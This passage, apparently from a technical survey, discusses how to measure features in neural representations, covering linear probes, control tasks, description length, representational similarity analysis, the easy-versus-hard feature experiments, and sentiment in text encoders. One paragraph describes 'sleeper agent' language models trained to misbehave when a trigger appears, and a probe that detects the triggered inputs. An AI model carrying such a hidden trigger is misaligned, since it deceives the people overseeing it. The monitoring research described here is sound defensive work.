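The three probes predict real tags equally well, but the large one can memorise nearly as well as it can tag, and even the linear probe memorises a great deal. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but more selective on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer encoded grammar no better.

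Other researchers soon questioned what the control measures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that the task is nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags. This would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. If a representation already identifies the word, the probe only has to learn which tag goes with it. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the probe is too powerful, or only that the representation records words clearly.

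Control tasks remain in use, often in adapted form. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original recipe for part-of-speech tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching, which copies a state into another run, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could score well from a state's position in the reasoning alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity here is the AUROC on the real labels minus the AUROC on the control labels, where AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity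 was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis and averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Because the feature a probe could memorise here is position instead of word identity, researchers have to identify that feature again for each new task.

### The cost of learning a property

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much work a probe needs to do. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this work in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob. With $K$ possible labels and no probe, each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, the label takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction. Bob does not have Alice's probe, so the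 total, called the description length, must also include the bits needed to convey the probe.

Voita and Titov have two ways of charging for it. The simpler one never transmits the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price, and both sides train the same probe on them. Alice uses that probe to encode the next batch, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until Bob has all the labels. Suppose there are $S$ batches, $B_1$ to $B_S$, and the first holds $n_1$ labels. Let $q_j$ be the probe trained on all batches before $B_j$, and let $y_m$ be the label that belongs to the representation $\mathbf{h}_m$. The total is then

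$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{m\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(y_m \mid \mathbf{h}_m)}$$

When a probe learns from few examples, the later batches take few bits to encode. The alternative method directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and weights that don't have to be precise need fewer bits. The two methods agreed closely.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. When the method also counted the bits needed to send the probe's weights, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random tags 470, compared with about 5,100 without any probe. On the layer below, where word vectors do not yet depend on context, the probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity would be negative. The real tags still took fewer bits to send, at 163 kilobits against 267 for the random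 tags.

A short description length is good evidence that a property is easily accessible, but description length can rank representations in the opposite order from prominence. In the two-dimensional example with long parallel streaks, a linear probe that estimates the best direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}$, from 40 labelled examples is right about 97% of the time. In the thousand-dimensional example with equal scatter, the same method needs about 4,000 examples to reach 95%. The streaks therefore give the shorter description, but their ABX accuracy is 50%, compared with 56% in the thousand-dimensional example.

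In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend using description length to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. They also ask researchers to report control tasks, use the simplest adequate probe and repeat the experiment with different random seeds and data splits. These precautions make it more reliable to claim that information is decodable, but they don't measure distances.

### Methods closer to the geometry

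Zhou and Srikumar (2021) designed *DIRECTPROBE* to study a representation without choosing a classifier. In one of their tasks, the same classifier's accuracy had varied by up to 8% between training runs. The algorithm starts with every labelled example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two clusters that share a label. It rejects a merger if the new cluster's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all its points, would overlap a cluster with another label. If one cluster per label remains, linear boundaries can separate the labels. The distance between two hulls then measures the gap between their labels.

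They used it to examine fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task. After they fine-tuned BERT to predict parts of speech, the smallest distance between two labels grew from 0.30 to 0.77, and the accuracy of the best classifier rose from 93.6% to 96.0%. Errors were also more common between labels that were close together. When they divided the pairs of labels into three bands by distance, 99% of the errors fell in the closest band, which contained 75% of the pairs.

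Such gaps are distances, but the method does not compare them with the variation inside each class. If two classes form parallel streaks, lengthening the streaks leaves the gap between them unchanged but lowers ABX accuracy towards chance. Multiplying every vector by ten makes every gap ten times as wide without changing any point's nearest neighbours. Cover's result also applies, so with fewer examples than dimensions, the method groups even randomly labelled points into one cluster per label.

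*Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) introduced the term "indicator tasks" for tests that do not train a classifier on labels, and proposed reporting them beside probe scores. Most of these tests compare vector similarities. One uses sets of four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped", where "bumped" is the odd one out in meaning and "strolling" is the odd one out in grammatical form. When the test used cosine similarities between BERT's English vectors to pick one outlier per set, it picked the odd meaning in 77% of the sets and the odd form in only 9%. Yet linear probes predicted grammatical features such as tense and number with an average F1 score of 93%, where F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of cases found. The two results are not fully comparable, because the probes used vectors for words in individual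 sentences, while the outlier test averaged each word's vectors over all its contexts.

Levy and colleagues then tried two ways of erasing grammatical information from the vectors. The first removed features in sequence, each time working on the vectors altered by the previous step. The second calculated every removal from the original vectors. The first method worked better by the probe scores, reducing F1 to 46%, compared with 64% for the second. But it also more than doubled the share of sets in which the odd form stood out, to 20%, and damaged the similarities between meanings. The second method reduced that share to under 4% and made the odd meaning stand out more often than before. It left grammar fairly easy to decode but nearly irrelevant to similarity, which is what someone searching by meaning needs.

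In another experiment, on stereotypical gender associations, a neighbour test detected bias that a linear probe missed after erasure. The probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, which is no better than guessing. The neighbour test correlates a word's original gender bias with the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours, and this correlation fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. Levy and colleagues conclude that the bias persists in a nonlinear form, as polarity does in the XOR example. But the correlation may have stayed high partly because each word has a separate vector for every context, so a word's neighbours may include the same word in other sentences.

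Levy and colleagues admit that there is no simple method for designing an indicator task and no obvious way to tell whether a score of 87% is high. A weak result also cannot show that information is absent.

Probe scores for different properties are also hard to compare because they have no common scale. Telling 250 speakers apart is a different task from telling 40 speech sounds apart, and the property involved in the easier task isn't necessarily the more prominent one. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore reverse the direction of prediction. Their Encoding Probe predicts the hidden state from a list of features, including acoustic measurements, the probabilities of different speech sounds and the speaker's identity. They fit a ridge regression and measure how much of the variance in held-out hidden states it fails to explain. Then they leave out one group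 of features, refit the regression and count the increase in unexplained variance as that group's contribution.

In the last layer of wav2vec 2.0, an ordinary linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 46.3%, averaged over classes. Yet in every layer, leaving out acoustic features increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out speaker identity did. Phonetic features also contributed more than speaker identity. The gap between probe accuracy and a feature's contribution was clearest after Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to identify speakers. Probes could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to those representations.

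A group with many features can explain more variance simply because it is large. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word features from 100 dimensions to 25, the measured contribution fell to 57% of its original value. They consider comparisons of one property across models safer than rankings of different properties within a model. A group's measured contribution also includes only the variance that the remaining features cannot explain, so two overlapping groups can both look unimportant.

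Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, study how a representation changes during training. A probe refit at every stage changes along with the network, so a rising score may reflect a better-adapted probe. They instead draw 256 random directions before training starts and never change them. At each stage, they measure how strongly the examples' positions along these directions relate to how difficult each example will be for the finished network.

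In a network trained to sort small images into 100 classes, the squared correlation between a refitted linear probe's predictions of difficulty and the true values rose from 0.011 to 0.189 during training. For the fixed directions, it rose only from 0.0019 to 0.0023. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk also calculate a linear alignment score, which for centred representations equals the share of total variance that a regression on the property explains. For two equally common classes, this is the between-class variance share. The alignment score for difficulty stayed at about 0.24% throughout training, less than half of what one of the 192 dimensions would hold if the variance were evenly spread. Difficulty became far more decodable without taking up more of the variance. In two other tasks, estimating the orientation of surfaces and filling in missing parts of images, both kinds of score rose.

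These experiments cover one property in fairly small image networks. Random directions, like the Encoding Probe, measure how much of the variation a property accounts for. They cannot show which examples are neighbours, so a separate distance test has to establish whether the property accounts for enough variation to affect that.

### What later layers could read and what they do read

There is a good argument that probes are the right instrument for studying a network and distances the wrong one. The next layer does not search for an input's nearest neighbours among other inputs. A typical unit in it multiplies the hidden state by learned weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function:

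$$\text{output} = f(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

A unit in the next layer computes $f(w \cdot h + b)$, which is the formula of a logistic regression apart from the choice of $f$. If a linear probe can decode a property, then a single such unit could, in principle, do the same. This holds even if the property accounts for a small share of the variance, because later weights can amplify a weak direction just as a refitted probe can. Transformers compare tokens by dot products in their attention layers, but only after multiplying the hidden states by learned matrices. Missing a property that one unit could pick up is therefore a limitation of k-means.

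Decodability is also the right standard when a trained classifier will use the representation. For privacy, it matters whether a probe can identify the speaker from stored speech vectors, even if speaker identity hardly affects the distances between them. Barez and colleagues describe a monitoring example from 2024, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. They took the difference between the average hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Positions along this direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, although they had not fitted it to examples of the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the two kinds of input formed clusters far apart, in which case the property was both decodable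 and prominent.

The argument from later layers establishes only what a network could use, which can differ from what it does use. The final layer is the simplest example. In Chandrasekhar and Melnyk's task of filling in missing image patches, this layer calculates 48 colour values from 192 dimensions, so at least 144 independent directions have no effect on its output. A probe can still use them. When they restricted their fixed probes to these directions, the alignment with difficulty rose from 0.06% to 0.94% during training, which means that information about difficulty had accumulated where the final layer could not use it.

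Earlier layers feed many later components, so reading off the weights is rarely enough. Researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the experimenter trains a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and removes the part of the hidden state that lies along them:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

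The network then continues from $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$. If its performance on a task drops, something along that direction mattered for the task. Activation patching replaces the part of the state along that direction with the corresponding part from another input. If the state comes from a sentence of praise and the patch from a complaint, the output should shift towards what the network produces for complaints.

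Both results can be disputed. Barez and colleagues warn that performance may survive an erasure because the network holds the same information elsewhere, and that a drop may come from damage to other properties. In the gender experiment, a linear probe's accuracy fell to chance but the neighbour test barely changed, so later layers, which are nonlinear, might still use whatever information remains. Patching can also change the output by a route that the network does not normally take. Still, these experiments directly test whether the network uses the information, which a probe score alone cannot do, even if the probe is highly selective or the description is short.

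Even a successful intervention does not show that the information is prominent in the representation's geometry. The next layer may depend on a direction with 0.4% of the variance because its weights amplify that direction. A search engine that ranks the stored vectors by cosine similarity does not apply those weights, so the same direction may have little effect on its rankings.

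## Experiments that train networks to compute an easy and a hard feature

A feature may account for little of a representation's variance because the network barely uses it, or because training left it with a small share even though the outputs depend on it. These cases are hard to tell apart in a pretrained model because nobody has a full list of the features it computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on artificial tasks where they knew every feature being computed and gave each one the same role.

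### Two outputs, one easy and one hard

In the simplest experiment, each input is a vector of 32 zeros and ones (the paper's appendix gives 64), and the network has two outputs. One output must report the easy feature, which is the value of a single input $A$. The other must report the hard feature, the parity of four other inputs:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A \qquad\qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

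Parity is 1 if an odd number of the four inputs are 1, so knowing only three of them gives no information about it. The remaining inputs are random, and the two features are independent. In the main runs, four inputs each carried a copy of the easy feature, to match the number that parity needs, but a single copy gave similar results.

The network has four hidden layers, the last with 64 units, and was trained on 4,096 examples. Over ten runs with different random starting weights, both outputs reached perfect accuracy on held-out data. Each output is a linear classifier on the last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer, so the network uses both features in the same way at that layer.

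To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, Lampinen and colleagues predict the representation from the feature, as the Encoding Probe does. Let $\phi(I)$ be the representation of input $I$, with the average representation subtracted, and let $W_f$ be the weights of the best linear regression from the feature's value to the representation. The variance explained is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f\, f(I) - \phi(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

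They fit the regression on one set of examples and calculate $R_f^2$ on another. For a feature with two values, the best prediction for each value is the mean representation of the examples with that value, so $R_f^2$ is the share of the variance in the representations that lies between the two classes.

The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*. At exactly 50% and 5%, and if the remaining variation is unrelated to either feature, two representations would lie this far apart on average:

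| The two inputs | Expected squared distance, as a multiple of the total variance |
|---|---|
| agree on both features | 0.9 |
| differ only in the hard feature | 1.1 |
| differ only in the easy feature | 2.9 |
| differ in both features | 3.1 |

With these distances, an ABX test on the hard feature could score little above 75% if the easy feature varied freely. In a quarter of the triples, A would differ from X in the easy feature and B would not, which would make B, the wrong answer, closer to X. The network's output layer uses the same 64 numbers and makes no mistakes.

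A linear probe can also predict the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the penultimate layer of an untrained network, whose weights are still random. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) similarly found that probes on images could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network. A near-perfect probe score is therefore not evidence that training put the feature there, unless the researcher also probes an untrained copy for comparison.

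Training nevertheless increased the easy feature's share of the variance a great deal, and learning parity, the hard feature, contributed to the increase. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance that feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on parity was improving fastest.

### Where the unequal shares come from

The easy feature might dominate the representation because the network learns it first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature had the larger share at first, but the easy feature quickly overtook it once its training began. The final gap was smaller than after simultaneous training, so learning order explains part of the gap.

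A natural way to compute parity, the hard feature, is to add up the four inputs, which gives a number from 0 to 4, and then check whether the sum is odd. Inputs with one 1 and inputs with three 1s have the same parity but different sums, so hidden units that respond to the sum respond to them differently. The network needs this variation to compute parity, but a regression on parity alone cannot explain it.

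A network can also compute parity in more than one way, unlike a feature it copies from a single input. For two inputs, parity is XOR, which the network can compute as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two methods produce different intermediate results, and no linear map turns one set into the other.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a second regression with a separate mean for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four inputs. Any function of those inputs, including every intermediate step, is linear in this larger set of labels. A large gap still remained after training on both features simultaneously. After training on the hard feature first, the gap vanished or, in some cases, slightly reversed in favor of the hard inputs. Only the two causes together account for the gap in these networks.

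However, the second regression favors the hard feature because it counts all variance explained by the four inputs, whether useful or not. Even in an untrained network, the 16 input patterns explain more variance than the easy feature does.

A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, networks learned two easy and two hard features. One of each kind was present in half the examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty, although accuracy was perfect for all four. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a common feature effectively receives more training updates, so the network learns it earlier.

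Part of this difference comes from how often each feature occurs. If a share $p$ of the examples has the feature and the class means lie $\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert$ apart, the between-class variance is $p(1-p)\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a feature present in half the examples and 0.09 for one present in a tenth, so the rarer feature would have only 36% as much variance even if the class means were equally far apart for both.

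How strongly a network represents a feature also depends on factors that have little to do with difficulty. Transformers trained to output several features of a letter string in sequence represented the earlier ones more strongly in the last layer before the output. In transformers trained on simple English sentences, a feature with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, explained far more variance in that layer than whether the noun was singular or plural.

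### Networks that favour the harder feature

Some networks represent a harder feature more strongly than an easier one. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image network to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Plain convolutional networks most strongly represented colour, the easiest of the three because a single pixel can reveal it. ResNets, which add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, most strongly represented shape, although they also learned colour first and shape last. When the pictures contained two further objects that the network had to ignore, and each feature had only two possible labels, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. One possible explanation for the original ResNet result is that shortcuts strengthen the representation of features that depend on a large area of the image. But when shortcuts were added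 to the small networks for binary inputs, those networks still represented the easier feature more strongly.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, can also reverse the order. At moderate dropout rates, small networks trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, ended up with slightly more variance for the hard feature than for the easy one. The order reversed only at the very end of training, and the easy feature still dominated when the networks were 90% to 95% accurate on the hard one. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature stayed ahead throughout, and transformers trained on letter strings kept the usual order despite dropout. The 2025 follow-up's remark that the biases generally persist under dropout is too broad for small networks trained with Adam.

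### What principal components leave out

Researchers often plot the first two principal components of a network's activations to see what it represents. For the network with one easy and one hard feature, this plot has two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature's values are mixed together in both. A reader would conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

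Discarding the lower components also affects the network's own outputs. Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top few components of the penultimate representation and passed the result to the output layer. With two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Each additional easy feature they trained a network to classify moved the hard feature down by one more component. In a model that computes hundreds of features, an important feature could therefore be in a much lower component.

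t-SNE, a plotting method that tries to keep near neighbours together, showed the hard feature more clearly when there was only one easy feature. This fits the earlier example of two long streaks, where nearest neighbours were right although most of the variance had nothing to do with the class. With four easy features, the hard one was difficult to make out in t-SNE plots as well.

Barez and colleagues point out that PCA has further drawbacks in large models. It forces all directions to be at right angles, while features may correlate or overlap. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering a model's output, though it has done better than some newer methods at locating where a model stores information.

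The sparse autoencoder, one of those newer methods, rewrites a representation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Lampinen and colleagues warn that it may also favour some features and miss others that matter. It is trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, so leaving out a feature with 5% of the variance adds only a tenth as much error as leaving out one with 50%.

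### Networks that look alike and compute different things

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the representations in two networks, or in a network and a brain. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes RSA as characterising a representation by the matrix of distances between the responses to a set of stimuli. The researcher presents the same inputs to both systems, calculates the distance between every pair of responses within each system, and correlates the two lists of distances. If the same pairs are close together in both systems, the correlation is high. The systems can have different numbers of units, which is why neuroscientists use RSA to compare networks with brain recordings.

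RSA is a distance-based evaluation, so a feature with a small share of the variance has little effect on the result. Hermann and Lampinen found that a network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone.

In the 2024 experiments, which trained networks on various pairs of features, two networks trained on the same two parity features were less similar to each other than each was to a network that computed only easy features. The similarity ranking barely changed when the researchers used cosine instead of Euclidean distances. Separately trained parity networks can arrive at different intermediate steps, which lowers their similarity, while easy features produce much the same geometry every time. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar pattern in image networks. Two networks trained to recognise texture, the hardest of their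 three visual features, had an RSA correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.62 for two shape networks and the same for two untrained networks.

RSA can therefore give a low score to two systems that do the same job and a high score to two that share only their easiest features. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this might explain why very different AI models match brain recordings about equally well. The experiments on small networks cannot establish whether it does, because nobody knows whether brains have similarly unequal representations.

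In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out when RSA can be trusted for two-layer linear networks. The second layer can compensate for almost any change to the first, so a network can compute the same function with almost any hidden representation. To demonstrate this in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, they changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed together as one picture, resembled two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every training image.

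Much less freedom remains if the network has to tolerate noise in its weights. Let $W_1$ be the first layer's weights, $W_2$ the second layer's, and $X$ the matrix of inputs. Braun and colleagues show that suitably scaled random errors in the weights raise the expected loss by an amount that depends on

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$$

The first term is the total size of the hidden representations and the second is the size of the weights that read them. Among all weights that solve the task perfectly, those that minimise this sum share the same matrix of pairwise similarities. The training data fully determine this matrix, so RSA is meaningful for such networks. This may also help explain why trained networks often resemble one another, since training tends to favour small weights.

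Lampinen and colleagues found that networks with smaller starting weights, which usually learn more task-specific representations, had a larger gap in prominence between the easy and the hard feature. Distances can therefore reflect the task without reflecting all of its features equally.

### The weak feature still controls its output

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the hard feature's 5% affects the small network's output by changing the representations directly. For each feature, they computed the difference between the average representations with and without it, then added multiples of that difference to the representations of test inputs. Moving far enough along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy output for every input and left the hard output unchanged. Moving along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard output and left the easy output unchanged unless the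 shift was extremely large.

Smaller shifts were enough for the hard feature because it had a smaller share of the variance, so its class means were closer together. If one feature has ten times the variance of another, its class means lie about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as far apart. A weakly represented feature may therefore be more vulnerable to accidental disturbance.

Unequal shares also affect classifiers later trained on the representation. Lampinen and colleagues created a new label that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well, and trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict it from the penultimate layer. They then tested the classifiers on examples where only one of the features was informative. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both had been weak predictors, but mostly on the easy one when both had been strong predictors.

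A probe can in principle amplify a weak direction, but it may not do so when a stronger one predicts the label nearly as well. A probe trained to detect one property may therefore detect an easier property that usually occurs with it. Testing the probe on examples that have only one of the two properties would reveal the mistake.

### Homomorphic encryption and the word "bias"

*Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption to show how little the geometry of a representation may reveal about the computation a system performs. *FHEON* (2025), a paper on privacy-preserving neural networks, describes homomorphic encryption as a way to calculate directly on encrypted data. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating on the original data. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that this is possible for arbitrary computations. A system could thus do a whole calculation on vectors that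 look meaningless to anyone without the key. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute features without representing them in any straightforward format, such as one that a linear probe can read.

The encryption argument works as a proof of possibility, but it describes a different failure from the one in the small networks. In those networks, a linear probe easily finds the hard feature and only distance-based evaluation misses it, whereas good encryption hides information from both methods. Encryption is also too slow for many practical uses, and the follow-up suggests that such computational demands may be one reason learned representations are usually simpler.

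In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues also ask whether "bias" is the right word for the unequal shares. One objection is that parity is a different kind of computation from copying an input, with more intermediate steps, so there is no reason to expect equal variance. The differences also affect how the network responds to disturbance and what later classifiers learn. Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with this view, but answer that the inferences people draw are biased whether or not the representation is. The objection seems right about the geometry. Distance measurements capture it correctly, and researchers go wrong when they treat a feature's share of the variance as a measure of its importance.

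A method that ignored variance and weighted all directions equally would mostly measure noise, because with only two outputs, at least 62 of the 64 directions in the penultimate layer have no effect on the network's outputs. Interventions provide better evidence, but researchers usually choose where to intervene using PCA, clustering or regression, and may never test a feature that those methods missed. The follow-up recommends starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and looking for whatever in the representation produces each part of it. Such a description is easy to write for two binary outputs but would be very long for a language model.

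### From small networks to large pretrained models

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune, Lampinen, Hermann and colleagues ran the closest test on a realistic network. They extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They classed a feature as complex if linear probes could decode it only from late layers. Colour detectors for grass and sky were among the simplest features, and detectors for whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Complex features tended to appear later in training (a correlation of nearly 0.5) and contributed less to the network's decisions.

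*Representation biases* cites this as evidence of similar biases in larger models, but Fel and colleagues scored a feature's importance by the average size of its contribution to the network's output, which depends on the output weights as well as the feature's variance. A low-variance feature with a large weight can therefore score as high as a high-variance feature with a small weight. In the small networks, the hard feature was exactly as important as the easy one but had a tenth of the variance. The method for extracting features also minimises reconstruction error, so it may have missed features with very small shares of the variance. The finding about training order does support one of the proposed causes at a realistic scale. Braun and colleagues add a mathematical account of how function and geometry can vary independently, but their demonstrations also use small networks.

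An exact replication in a large model would need two features known to play equal roles, which pretraining doesn't provide. A language model learns to predict the next token, which depends on sentiment or tense more in some sentences than in others. Features of real text also correlate, so separate regressions can attribute the same variance to two of them. Lampinen and colleagues kept their features independent to avoid this. They also expect large models, which are rarely trained until they stop improving, to resemble the earlier stages of their small networks, where the easy feature dominated even with Adam and dropout.

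In the small networks, a feature can completely determine an output while accounting for only 5% of the variance. The similarly small shares that Moghadasi measured for sentiment in text encoders therefore do not mean that sentiment is unimportant to those models. But the experiments do not explain why those shares are so low. Sentiment could be hard to compute, learned late, or of little use for the training task.

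## Probe accuracy and cosine similarity measured side by side in text embedding models

In October 2026, Moghadasi measured sentiment by both probe accuracy and cosine similarity on the same vectors from eleven frozen pretrained encoders. The encoders were released between 2021 and 2026 and range from about 22 million to 4 billion parameters.

### Eleven encoders and two sets of film reviews

The material came from SST-2 and MR, two collections of labelled sentences from film reviews. Moghadasi ran the probe and the retrieval test described earlier on both, with 1,066 test sentences for MR. MAP appears here as a percentage. A third measure, the Attribute Alignment Gap, compares average similarities directly:

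$$\mathrm{AAG} = \underset{y_i = y_j}{\mathbb{E}}\left[\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)\right] - \underset{y_i \neq y_j}{\mathbb{E}}\left[\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)\right]$$

The first average is over all pairs of sentences with the same label $y$, and the second is over all pairs with different labels. The gap is zero if same-label pairs are, on average, as similar as different-label pairs.

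These are the SST-2 results for seven of the encoders and for GloVe+SIF, an older method that takes a weighted average of word vectors. The last column gives the MAP after a repair described below.

| Encoder | Year | Probe accuracy | MAP | Gap | MAP after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe+SIF | – | 74.7 | 54.4 | 0.024 | – |
| MiniLM | 2021 | 77.4 | 54.8 | 0.015 | 66.2 |
| E5-large | 2022 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 0.023 | 90.1 |
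| mxbai-large | 2024 | 87.0 | 73.0 | 0.064 | 88.4 |
| Arctic-large | 2024 | 82.2 | 54.4 | 0.005 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 2025 | 91.3 | 64.3 | 0.029 | 90.3 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 2026 | 90.8 | 73.6 | 0.034 | 91.8 |
| Jina-v5-small | 2026 | 86.2 | 63.2 | 0.039 | 85.1 |

Qwen3-Embedding-4B has the best probe score of the eleven encoders, 91.3%, but its retrieval score is only 64.3. In its embeddings, the average cosine similarity between two sentences with the same polarity is just 0.029 higher than between two with opposite polarity. Across all encoders and both datasets, this gap ranges from 0.003 to 0.064 and does not grow with model size or release year.

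### How blind cosine similarity is

Moghadasi concludes that systems relying on cosine similarity are "effectively blind" to sentiment. This is nearly right for MiniLM and Arctic-large, which score close to the 50 or so expected from a random ranking. It is too strong for Harrier-0.6B, which scores 73.6 on SST-2 and 75.6 on MR. MAP also covers the entire ranking of several hundred sentences, while a customer reads perhaps the first ten results. Most nearest neighbours may have the right label, as in the earlier example of two long streaks, so the top results can be good even when MAP is modest.

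The gap is harder to interpret than MAP because it depends on how tightly an encoder packs its vectors. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that the E5 models give cosine similarities between 0.6 and 1 even for pairs of sentences that human raters considered very dissimilar. In such a narrow band, a difference of 0.02 means more than it would in a model that uses most of the scale. For two equally common classes, the gap is half the squared distance between the class means of the length-1 vectors, and the total variance is $1-\bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average similarity of two random sentences. Hence

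$$\text{between-class variance share} = \frac{\mathrm{AAG}}{2\,(1-\bar{c})}$$

With a gap of 0.023, the share is 5.8% if the average similarity is 0.8, but 1.3% if it is 0.1. This could help explain why E5-large retrieves far better than GloVe+SIF even though their gaps are almost identical.

Moghadasi acknowledges the problem and advises reading the gap alongside MAP, but also writes that MAP follows the gap rather than probe accuracy. The published figures do not support that. Across the eleven encoders, MAP correlates slightly more strongly with probe accuracy than with the gap, at 0.77 versus 0.71 on SST-2 and 0.86 versus 0.82 on MR, so encoders with better probe scores tend to retrieve better. Packing also determines whether cosine or a rank-based measure works better, according to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), which compared nineteen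 measures.

The clearest reason to distrust small gaps comes from Moghadasi's own test of nine attributes on three encoders. When news articles were sorted into four broad topics, the gap was only 0.020 to 0.080, although a probe on Harrier-0.6B beat the majority-class baseline by 62.9 percentage points. If a gap of 0.02 meant that a model was blind to an attribute, E5-large would be blind to topic, which Moghadasi says dominates the geometry. Subjectivity (42.8 points above baseline), emotion, irony and stance on climate change also had gaps below 0.06.

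Offensiveness and hate speech served as controls. Their gaps were close to zero, and probes on Harrier-0.6B did no better than the baseline, with lifts of 0.3 and −1.6 points, so the probe and distance results agreed. Moghadasi describes both properties as absent from the representation, but the scores don't establish that. When one class is much more common, a probe can fail to beat the majority guess in accuracy and still rank offensive messages above harmless ones more often than not.

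The main comparison also favours the probe, which gets 4,000 labels and standardised features while cosine similarity gets neither. A fairer test would give both methods labels, as *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* does by comparing a probe with a vote among labelled nearest neighbours. On personas in long dialogues, the probe's AUROC was still 0.18 to 0.23 higher. On single sentences with five grades of sentiment, its lead was only 0.029 to 0.091. That result comes from three chat models instead of dedicated encoders, and the probe may have been weak because it had only about 800 training sentences for vectors of some 4,000 dimensions. Still, the result suggests that part of the difference Moghadasi measured comes from the labels.

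### The same predictions with any cosine

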